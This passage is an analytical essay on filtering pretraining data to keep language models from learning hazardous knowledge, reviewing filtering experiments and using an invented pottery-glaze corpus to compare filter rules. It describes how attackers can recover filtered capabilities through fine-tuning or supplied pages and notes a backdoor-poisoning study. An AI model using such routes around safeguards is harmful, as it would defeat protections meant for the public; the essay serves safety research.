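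If models that know every step still can't produce the method when they have the headings and room to reason, then labeling documents one at a time misses very little, at least for models of that size. If they succeed only with the headings, the danger is confined to users who already know the outline, and a developer could concentrate on withholding the details those users lack. If the bare question is enough, document labels have failed, and the number of mentions at which the models begin to succeed would be the first measured value for a cap on corpus coverage.

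## What filtered models still know

Developers need to know what models can do after filtering, as well as what they might assemble in principle. If ordinary document filters already keep a model from learning a subject, the remaining documents don't jointly teach much of it, and combination hazards may matter little in practice. Three teams have published scores for models trained with and without a filter. A fourth result, on an OpenAI model, points in the opposite direction from theirs.

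Raw scores are awkward to compare because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the score above chance survives filtering:

share left = (filtered score − chance) / (unfiltered score − chance)

A share of 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing, and a share of 1 means the filter changed nothing.

### Ignorance at 6.9 billion parameters

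O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web corpus of 410 million documents, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific papers and worked questions. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered by the term search, either alone or followed by the classifier. The term search alone removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the late stage. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed in the late stage to 4.96%.

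The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on proxy knowledge related to biological weapons. It is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a harder version, the model was never shown the options together, and the team checked which of the four answers it gave the highest probability. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

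| Removed in main stage | Removed in late stage | Options shown | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| all documents with the terms | all documents with the terms | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| all documents with the terms | those the classifier rejected | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| those the classifier rejected | those the classifier rejected | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
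| those the classifier rejected | all documents with the terms | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models were close to guessing. The share left was between 0 and 16%, compared with between 50% and 65% when the options were shown. The scores with options shown are a poor guide to what a model knows about the filtered subject, because it can rule some options out with ordinary biology or by the way they are worded.

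Unfamiliarity with the test format didn't explain the gap in scores between the filtered and unfiltered models. The filter might have removed so many exam-style documents that the models no longer knew how to take the test, so the team trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two percentage points, and the gap remained.

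The filtered models were also slow to relearn the target subject. The team fine-tuned them on the 24,453 papers that define it, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for much longer. If the permitted documents had already supplied most of the pieces, a small amount of the missing text should have been enough for the models to relearn the subject quickly. The slow relearning is only indirect evidence that the documents had not done so, and the team itself says that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms.

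### Harmless pages among the removed ones

These results don't show that removing hazardous documents is enough, because the filter removed many documents that weren't hazardous. Even the papers that define the target contain only proxy knowledge, and the filter removed much more than those papers. O'Brien and colleagues sampled the documents removed by the classifier version and found a news report on oil prices that mentioned the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a translation exercise that mentioned drought. They also found ordinary medical papers, including a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease.

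In effect, the filter excluded a subject imprecisely, removing a good deal of the material around it as well. The result supports the claim that such a filter leaves a model of this size unable to recall the subject's facts. Some of the removed pages may have been dangerous only in combination, and the experiment can't show how much removing them contributed.

The four filters allow a rough comparison. Using the term search alone throughout removed nearly twice as many late-stage documents as adding the classifier did, including many that the classifier would have kept. Averaged over the two versions of the test, the models trained with the term search alone scored 29.9%, and those with the classifier throughout scored 30.5%. With about a thousand questions, chance can move a score by a point or two, so this difference is too small to mean anything. Models of this size apparently learned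 little from the extra pages that the test could detect. That fits the results for protein models, where removing the neighbours of viral proteins had little effect until the models were large.

Testing a narrower filter would be more informative. The team also released a model trained with the higher classifier threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage, but the published results compare only the wider filters. Since the models are public, anyone could run this test. It would not isolate combination hazard, because a narrow filter also misses more pages that state the facts outright. But if the narrow filter worked as well as the wide ones, that would support labelling documents individually.

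### A third of what lay above chance

Anthropic's result is more modest. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models, one on unfiltered text and one on text that their classifier had passed. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. The study concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the test questions again came from WMDP.

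Filtering lowered the accuracy of a model described only as medium-sized from 33.7% to 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. Chance is 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or harmless science questions. Lower thresholds removed more, and the main loss was then in chemistry and biology.

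Two thirds is a lot to remain after filtering, and there are several possible reasons. The classifier may have missed documents that state the answers, or harmless documents may together have supplied them. The model may also have relied on how the questions were worded. O'Brien and colleagues found that even their filtered models correctly answered 49% to 57% of the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering doesn't stop a model from picking the answer that looks most likely, so part of the 5.8 points may not reflect knowledge of weapons.

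If so, the filter removed more than a third of the real knowledge. But the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only one of them involves combination.

### Medicine as the forbidden subject

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their forget domain, which covers a whole profession's knowledge rather than a few thousand specialised papers. They compared a document filter with their token filter on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The token filter's classifier reads the text on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.

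They express the results as a compute slowdown. Take a filtered model and measure how well it predicts medical text. Then find how much computing an unfiltered model needs to predict that text equally well:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same result

For the largest models, the document filter gave a slowdown of about 30 times, and the better of two token methods gave more than 7,000. When developers scale model and data together, compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. On that basis, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with filtered documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the one with filtered tokens about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million. That last model is smaller than any in the main series, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending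 a trend line, and I would read it more as "very large" than as a measurement.

Measuring how well a model predicts medical text also overstates the effect of a token filter. The filter stops the model from learning to produce medical words, so the model will assign them low probability whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and gave the largest models exams as well. Models with either kind of filter scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. A judging model rated the token-filtered models' answers to everyday health questions correct ten to twenty times less often than the unfiltered model's. The document filter harmed these answers less.

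The filtered models still used medical vocabulary, though one produced the false claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A simple classifier trained on their internal activations could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as with an unfiltered model, though not one branch of medicine from another.

The gap between 30 and 7,000 matters for combination hazard. Both filters targeted medicine, but the document filter kept pages that mentioned it only in passing. A model that reads enough such pages seems to learn a fair amount of medicine from them, as GPT-2 picked up French from English pages. This is a real case of documents that each deserve a harmless label adding up to something the filter was meant to prevent. It is a mild case, since every fragment was visibly medical and a finer label caught it. Nothing marks the oven temperature in the baker's electricity complaint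 as part of a filtered subject. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in strictness, because each filter used its own best threshold.

Rathi and Radford tested how quickly their models could relearn medical knowledge by fine-tuning them on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the one treated with RMU, a method that makes a finished model forget. The model trained with the strictest token filter needed 13 times as many as the RMU model.

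### Why a widening gap counts against easy reconstruction

Both kinds of filter in the medical experiment became more effective as the models grew. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, as it did for the protein models. If models could rebuild medicine from biology, chemistry and stray remarks, the gap should have narrowed, because larger models are better at drawing conclusions. At these sizes, models evidently learn medicine much better by reading medical text than by working it out from everything else.

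This is the best available evidence that models don't relearn a filtered subject from the text a document filter leaves behind. However, the slowdown measures how far a filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one, while harm depends on what the filtered model can do. If 100 times more computing makes the slowdown ten times larger, the filtered model falls further behind but still gains as much as an unfiltered model would from ten times more computing. In the medical experiment, filtered models kept improving on medical text as they grew, only more slowly, so a filter like that delays a capability but doesn't rule it out.

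Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. When the labels were otherwise good, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. Some of what a filtered model still knows therefore likely comes from pages or phrases that the classifier should have caught. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text.

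They also note a weakness that better labels wouldn't fix. Their classifier looks for medical knowledge as a proxy for text that improves medical ability, but some text may improve the ability without containing the knowledge. They consider the proxy good enough in practice because the filtered models did so badly. That conclusion is fair for medicine in models with 1.8 billion parameters.

### Why these sizes can't speak for frontier models

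The three experiments provide little evidence about frontier models that reason at length. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and they scored single answers. For the version with hidden options, they measured the probability of each answer, so the model could not write anything out. Rathi and Radford also scored short answers. Yet in the experiments on invented facts, models needed to write out the intermediate step to join facts from separate documents. The filtering studies therefore tested models under the condition in which they are least likely to combine facts.

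The models were also weak even without filtering, so they had little knowledge from which to infer what filtering removed. With easily guessed questions removed, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size that Meta released in 2024, scored 65%.

Rathi and Radford warn that filtering may follow a U-shaped curve, becoming more effective up to some model size and then losing its effect, because a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or from a handful in its prompt. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. In a real corpus, a filter will almost certainly miss some examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it difficult to ensure that no harmful material remains because the datasets are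 so large.

Even if the curve does turn, filtering could make a model easier to monitor. Rathi and Radford argue that a model that has to work out a forbidden subject from scratch must do so in writing, which gives a monitor much more text to inspect than if the model recalled the answer at once. This argument is persuasive only where the developer has kept the weights private.

### A filter that failed on gpt-oss

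The contrary result, that a filter had little effect on gpt-oss, concerns a much larger model. Casper and colleagues attribute it to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss after downloading it. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let it browse the web and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles by writing and running code. Even then, the model scored below o3, another OpenAI model, which the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored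 at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

None of this evidence measures the effect of filtering. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 doesn't isolate that effect because the two differ in much more than their data, and Casper and colleagues give no figures for the filtering result. They explain that results depend on how developers build the filter. That may be right, since a classifier that misses many documents would fail at any model size. Model size could also matter, but they consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

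The test conditions may also explain the result. If the filtered model could browse, it could have looked up much of what the filter removed, and the scores would then differ little even if the filter had worked. Casper and colleagues' short account doesn't settle whether that happened. The gpt-oss result is a reason to distrust claims that filtering always works at scale, but it is not evidence that harmless documents combined to defeat the filter.

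### Single facts and joined facts

A model may be able to derive a fact it can't recall, or it may know all the facts an answer needs but fail to combine them. A test that distinguished these cases would be far more informative about combination hazard than an overall score. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio evaluates factual knowledge and does not directly measure the ability to cause harm, which may also require skills such as using tools. Most of their sample questions ask for one fact, and a few ask for an explanation or a likely cause. They split their results by whether a question is easy to guess and whether the options are visible, but not by how many facts an answer needs. Chen and colleagues don't report such a split either.

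The medical exams come closest to testing whether filtered models can combine facts. Rathi and Radford describe the US licensing questions as a reasoning benchmark because they present a clinical situation, while the Indian entrance exams test medical knowledge more directly. Filtered models scored near chance on both, as one would expect whether or not they could combine facts, because a model that lacks the facts has nothing to combine. The result would have been informative only if filtered models had passed one exam and failed the other.

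A low score on a test of a subject's facts is reassuring if the dangerous capability consists of those facts, but less so for a combination hazard, whose pieces may lie outside the subject. If a developer filters out baking, the model should fail a quiz drawn from baking books. But the quiz has no question about the baker's electricity complaint, so the score can't show whether the model learned the oven temperature from that complaint.

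This problem is especially serious in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, because the filter's list of terms came from the same collection of papers as the test questions. That is a sensible way to check that a filter does what its designer intended, but the model would still score at chance even if it had a route to hazardous knowledge that neither the filter nor the test covers.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

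Users can put text that was filtered out of a model's training data into their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, each question answerable from its abstract. They asked models the questions without the abstracts ("closed-book") and then with them ("open-book"). The filtered models performed well on the open-book version because they had retained enough general biology to understand the abstracts.

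Each question needed only one abstract, so this tested reading comprehension rather than the ability to combine facts across documents. Still, models combine facts in a prompt more reliably than facts from separate training documents. A filter may therefore only move that step from training to use, when a user or search tool gathers the pages and the model combines the facts in them.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that giving a filtered model a search tool adds much danger, because someone with the tool could search without the model. That is a good argument when the dangerous information is on one page, but when it is spread over nine, most of the work is finding the pages and recognising that they belong together, and a model with a search tool could do that.

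A filtered model may be bad at searching for the information it lacks. To look up how long to soak the plums, it has to know that plums for this cake need soaking, and a wide enough filter will have removed that knowledge. A user who already knows the outline can supply it and leave the model to find the details. Filtering should therefore protect better against people who don't know what to ask than against people who do, but I know of no experiment that has measured the difference. Chen and colleagues list whether prompting can recover filtered capabilities as a question for future work.

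Circuit breaking covers this gap, at least partly. It trains a finished model so that its internal activity is scrambled when it processes harmful text but stays the same on harmless text. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book questions too. However, fine-tuning, or further training, quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same articles taught the filtered models nothing about the forbidden subject. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protects against either supplied pages or fine-tuning, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who used both.

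A company that runs its own model has more options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only, which would make the model's ability to read supplied text useful. It could also check what users paste in for pages that are harmless separately but worrying together, although it can't see what users do elsewhere.

For an open model, the developer has to estimate before release how much information users will be able to supply. A margin built into the filter is enough only if they can supply just a few facts. Once users attach a search tool, which can supply any published fact, no margin is large enough for a capability whose pieces are all easy to find on the web. The filter's remaining protection then depends on whether the model or its user knows which pieces to look for.

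## What each rule would remove from the same corpus

A rule that is applied to groups of documents could catch every combination hazard and still be poor if it discarded most of the corpus. Published results don't show whether this would happen, because each team filtered a different corpus for a different subject. The rules are easier to compare on an invented corpus small enough to count by hand.

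### A thousand documents and one glaze

Suppose a guild of potters keeps the recipe for a blue glaze secret. To make the glaze, a potter needs four facts: the clay (A), the kind of ash (B), the drying time (C) and the kiln temperature (D). Anyone who knows B and the temperature at which that ash melts (E) can work out D. A developer has 1,000 documents and wants to train a model that can't supply the recipe.

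| What the documents hold | Number |
|---|---|
| A, the clay | 200 |
| B, the ash | 100 |
| C, the drying time | 40 |
| D, the kiln temperature | 5 |
| E, the ash's melting point | 60 |
| everything, in one guide | 1 |
| none of these facts | 594 |

No document except the guide contains more than one of the four facts. For now, suppose that the developer's classifiers make no mistakes, that one document is enough to teach a model a fact, and that a model with all four facts has the recipe.

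Filtering by document label removes only the guide, because every other page is harmless on its own. The other pages still contain all four facts needed for the recipe.

Under the keystone principle, the developer must withhold some piece. Withholding D, the rarest, removes only five documents, or six counting the guide. But a model can still infer D from the remaining documents, because 100 of them name the ash and 60 give its melting point.

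A labeller who imagined Quist's expert reader would have noticed this. They would judge the documents in turn and remove whichever piece arrived last. If the order is random, that piece is C in 51% of cases, D together with E in 29%, B in 16% and A in 4%. This procedure always leaves the recipe incomplete, but it removes about 64 documents on average, including the guide.

A minimum cut compares all the ways to break the recipe. The developer can remove every document that holds A, B or C, or every document that holds D or E:

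A: 200; B: 100; C: 40; D and E: 5 + 60 = 65

C is the cheapest, so the cut removes 41 documents, including the guide.

Suppose the developer limits coverage to two of the four components, though that number is debatable. Removing C, D and E takes out 105 documents and leaves A and B. Removing B and D also takes out 105 and leaves A and C, because E is useless without B. Removing the guide as well brings either total to 106. A developer who overlooked E would remove only C, D and the guide, 46 documents in total, and would wrongly believe that two components remained when a reader could still get three.

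Finally, suppose a topic cluster on pottery contains 450 documents, including all 406 that hold any of the facts. Removing the cluster also discards 44 documents that hold none of them.

| Rule | Documents removed | Facts left | Can a reader get the recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document label | 1 | A, B, C, D, E | yes |
| Rarest piece | 6 | A, B, C, E | yes, because B and E give D |
| Minimum cut | 41 | A, B, D, E | no |
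| Coverage limit of two | 106 | A, B | no |
| Topic cluster | 450 | none | no |

A rule about collections therefore doesn't have to remove much. The minimum cut removes 4% of the corpus, while the topic cluster removes 45%. The reason to use rules that remove more is that they still work when some of the assumptions are wrong.

### When two documents slip through

If the classifier catches 95% of the documents it is looking for, it removes on average 38 of the 40 documents that hold C and leaves two. If misses are independent, the chance of catching all 40 is about 13%.

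The topic filter and the coverage limit would also leave about two C documents if they missed 5% of their targets. But the minimum cut leaves plenty of documents on A, B and D, so the model would lack the recipe only if two documents were too few to teach it C. After the coverage limit, the model would also have to learn E from about three documents, or D from one that slipped through. After the topic filter, it would have to learn A from about ten, B from five, C from two and E from three. The minimum cut is therefore the most vulnerable to classifier misses of the three rules that break the recipe.

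Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how often a fact must appear in training data for a model to learn it. They invented 20,000 people, wrote between 1 and 256 short biographies of each, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Their model, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% as appearances increased from about 10 to 100. By this measure, the model would learn almost nothing about C from two documents, and it would not learn D from the five documents that state it.

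The number of appearances needed for recall depends on the training conditions. When Lu and Zhang trained on biographies alone, recall rose most steeply at two to four appearances by the end of training. A model trained with 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute, needed about 1.5 times as many appearances in web text to reach the same recall, although its general prediction error was only about 2% higher. A developer who tracked only the general error would not see that the threshold had moved.

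Model size probably matters more. The link between how many documents cover a fact and whether a model can recall it is well established, and *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reported a strong correlation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models retain rarer facts.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how model size and the amount of literature on a topic affect accuracy. They asked 16 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for scholarly references on 24 topics, and checked whether the references were real. The two factors together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. In three of the four model families, ten times as many parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ten times as much literature raised it by only about 0.08.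 If those slopes held, a model ten times larger could do as well with several hundred times less text. They may not hold for a single fact, since additional papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

Models can also learn some facts from very few appearances. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that it learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times, and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model treated these as true 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents and 32% with 500. A false fact conflicts with what the model has already learned, so an invented drying time might be easier to teach.

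A different experiment suggests that developers should consider the number of documents left rather than their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 planted documents were enough to give models a hidden fault at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The planted behaviour was designed to be learned, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to scattered facts.

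Even the number of documents can be misleading. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model that saw one sentence repeated was much worse at applying the fact than a model that saw varied restatements, questions and implications. A model may therefore learn C less well from forty copies of one page than from ten pages by different potters.

Suppose that a model needs *k* documents to learn a fact. The minimum cut then has to leave fewer than *k* that hold C:

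C documents to remove = 40 − (k − 1), or none if k is above 40

If *k* is 1, the developer must remove all 40 documents. If *k* is 3 or more, the classifier that leaves two documents removes enough, and if *k* is 10, removing 31 is enough. If *k* is above 40, the model can't learn C, and removing the guide is more than enough. The disagreement over whether to use document labels or rules about collections is therefore partly about the size of *k*.

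Developers should not rely too heavily on this reasoning. It implies that a model that needs ten documents to learn a fact would learn nothing from one guide, yet few developers would feel safe leaving the guide in. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) also points out that there may be no clear moment at which a model has learned a fact. It proposes plotting recall against the number of encounters, so *k* is better understood as a rising probability than as a fixed threshold.

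### A route nobody listed

The rarest-piece rule failed because the developer overlooked E, and the minimum cut could fail in the same way. Suppose that 30 of the 594 supposedly irrelevant documents describe how damp the guild's workshop is (F), and that a potter who knows the clay (A) and the dampness can work out the drying time (C). The recipe would then be complete again even if the classifier caught every C document.

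The minimum cut is again the most fragile of the three. The coverage limit still works despite this mistake. With C, D and E gone, the model can recover C through the unnoticed rule, but it still has no kiln temperature. The topic filter also still works, even if the 30 documents on dampness fall outside its boundary, because it has removed the clay as well.

The two ways of reaching the coverage limit remove the same number of documents but do not protect equally well. Suppose the developer removes B and D instead of C, D and E, and nobody notices a way to infer B. Once the model has B, it can combine it with E to get D, which completes the recipe. With C, D and E removed, no single mistake is enough to complete it.

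If the developer does notice the link between A and F, the best cut changes completely. Blocking C now means removing 70 documents, while keeping C and removing D and E takes out only 65. A developer who updates the list of routes may have to restore documents that an earlier filter removed.

When Wang and colleagues searched the Gemma model using only its answers, they found 828 valid chains, covering 76% of their target facts. They found two thirds more chains when they added names read from its internal activity. A developer who stopped after the simpler search would have had no sign that the extra chains existed.

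Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest real test of narrow versus wide removal in *Rewriting History*. They retrained two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on short stretches of their original pretraining data. They chose simple facts, such as a country's capital, that each model had first learned during that stretch, and replaced related documents with unrelated ones.

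Replacing every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half changed between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents and stopped the models from learning the facts at all.

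An unnoticed route would produce that pattern, and Nadkarni and colleagues mention chains of facts across several documents as one possible reason. They also mention documents from earlier in training, which they had left in place. That explanation is simpler and may account for much of the result. Telling the two apart would require an experiment that filtered the corpus from the start.

Unsafe pictures also remained in *No Safe Dose* when a different filter labelled the training images, so switching to another document label didn't solve the problem, although each filter may have missed different images. The rate of unsafe pictures rose to 23.1% when the training images were real instead of synthetic.

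### Who may see the list

Like any guide to keystones, the list of facts that a minimum cut or a coverage limit requires has to stay secret.

The people and programs that run the filter need only part of the list. For the minimum cut, their instructions mention only the drying time. For the coverage limit, they have to recognise C, D and E, so more of the list has to be shared outside the small group that drew it up. This makes the coverage limit the rule most exposed to a leak at this stage. A thief who saw even an instruction to remove C would learn which piece the model lacks.

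A topic filter needs only a boundary around pottery, which the developer can publish without revealing the recipe. If the developer decides that nobody may write the list, the only rules left in the table are document labels, which remove one document and fail, and the topic cluster, which removes 450.

### What the removed documents were worth

The counts so far treat all documents as equally useful, but the pages on drying time could be good general textbooks. If an average C page is more than about 1.6 times as useful as an average D or E page, removing D and E is the better cut, even though it takes out 25 more documents.

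The counts also assume that the filter removes nothing by accident. At its worst, O'Brien and colleagues' term search had 98% recall and 44% precision. A filter for C with those rates would remove 89 documents, including 39 of the 40 it should remove and about 50 harmless ones. That is more than twice the ideal 40, but still only a fifth of the topic cluster. Precision would probably be lower in a real corpus, where the target makes up a much smaller share of the text.

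Nobody has measured how much useful ability a model would lose under each of the five rules on a single real corpus. Rathi and Radford come closest for broad filters. They removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens in a series of runs and found that stricter filtering also made models worse at the subjects they were supposed to keep. The loss was smaller in larger models, since they could learn those subjects from the text that remained.

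Wang and colleagues compared a minimum cut with wholesale removal more directly, in unlearning experiments. When the unlearning method also trained Gemma on knowledge it should keep, the model gave the same answers as before to 84% of nearby questions after a minimum cut and to only 20% after wholesale removal, though the cut broke fewer chains. These figures include damage from unlearning in a finished model, which filtering avoids, so the loss from a wide filter should be smaller.

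Removing neighbouring subjects may also add less protection than the extra data loss suggests. *Beyond Data Filtering* compares two filters on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took an attacker 85 million tokens of training after the narrow filter and 92 million after the wide one, so removing three more fields increased the training needed by only about 8%. That test measured relearning, though, and a wide filter might give more protection when a model has to infer the missing subject.

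The largest made-up part of the example is how often each component recurs. A developer could estimate this by searching a corpus for the relevant terms, but Nadkarni and colleagues found that only a fraction of the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact could answer a question about that fact. Such a search would overstate how many documents supply C, and it would miss those that describe the drying time in unexpected words.

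Real topics also vary far more than 5 to 200 documents. Smith and colleagues' topics ranged from those with millions of scholarly works to those with fewer than 50. If 4,000 documents held C instead of 40, a classifier that caught 95% of them would leave 200, which is more than Lu and Zhang's small model needed to recall most facts. To leave only two, the classifier would have to catch 99.95%. Removing a common component therefore discards more documents and is harder to do completely, which gives the developer two reasons to look for a rare one that has no substitute.
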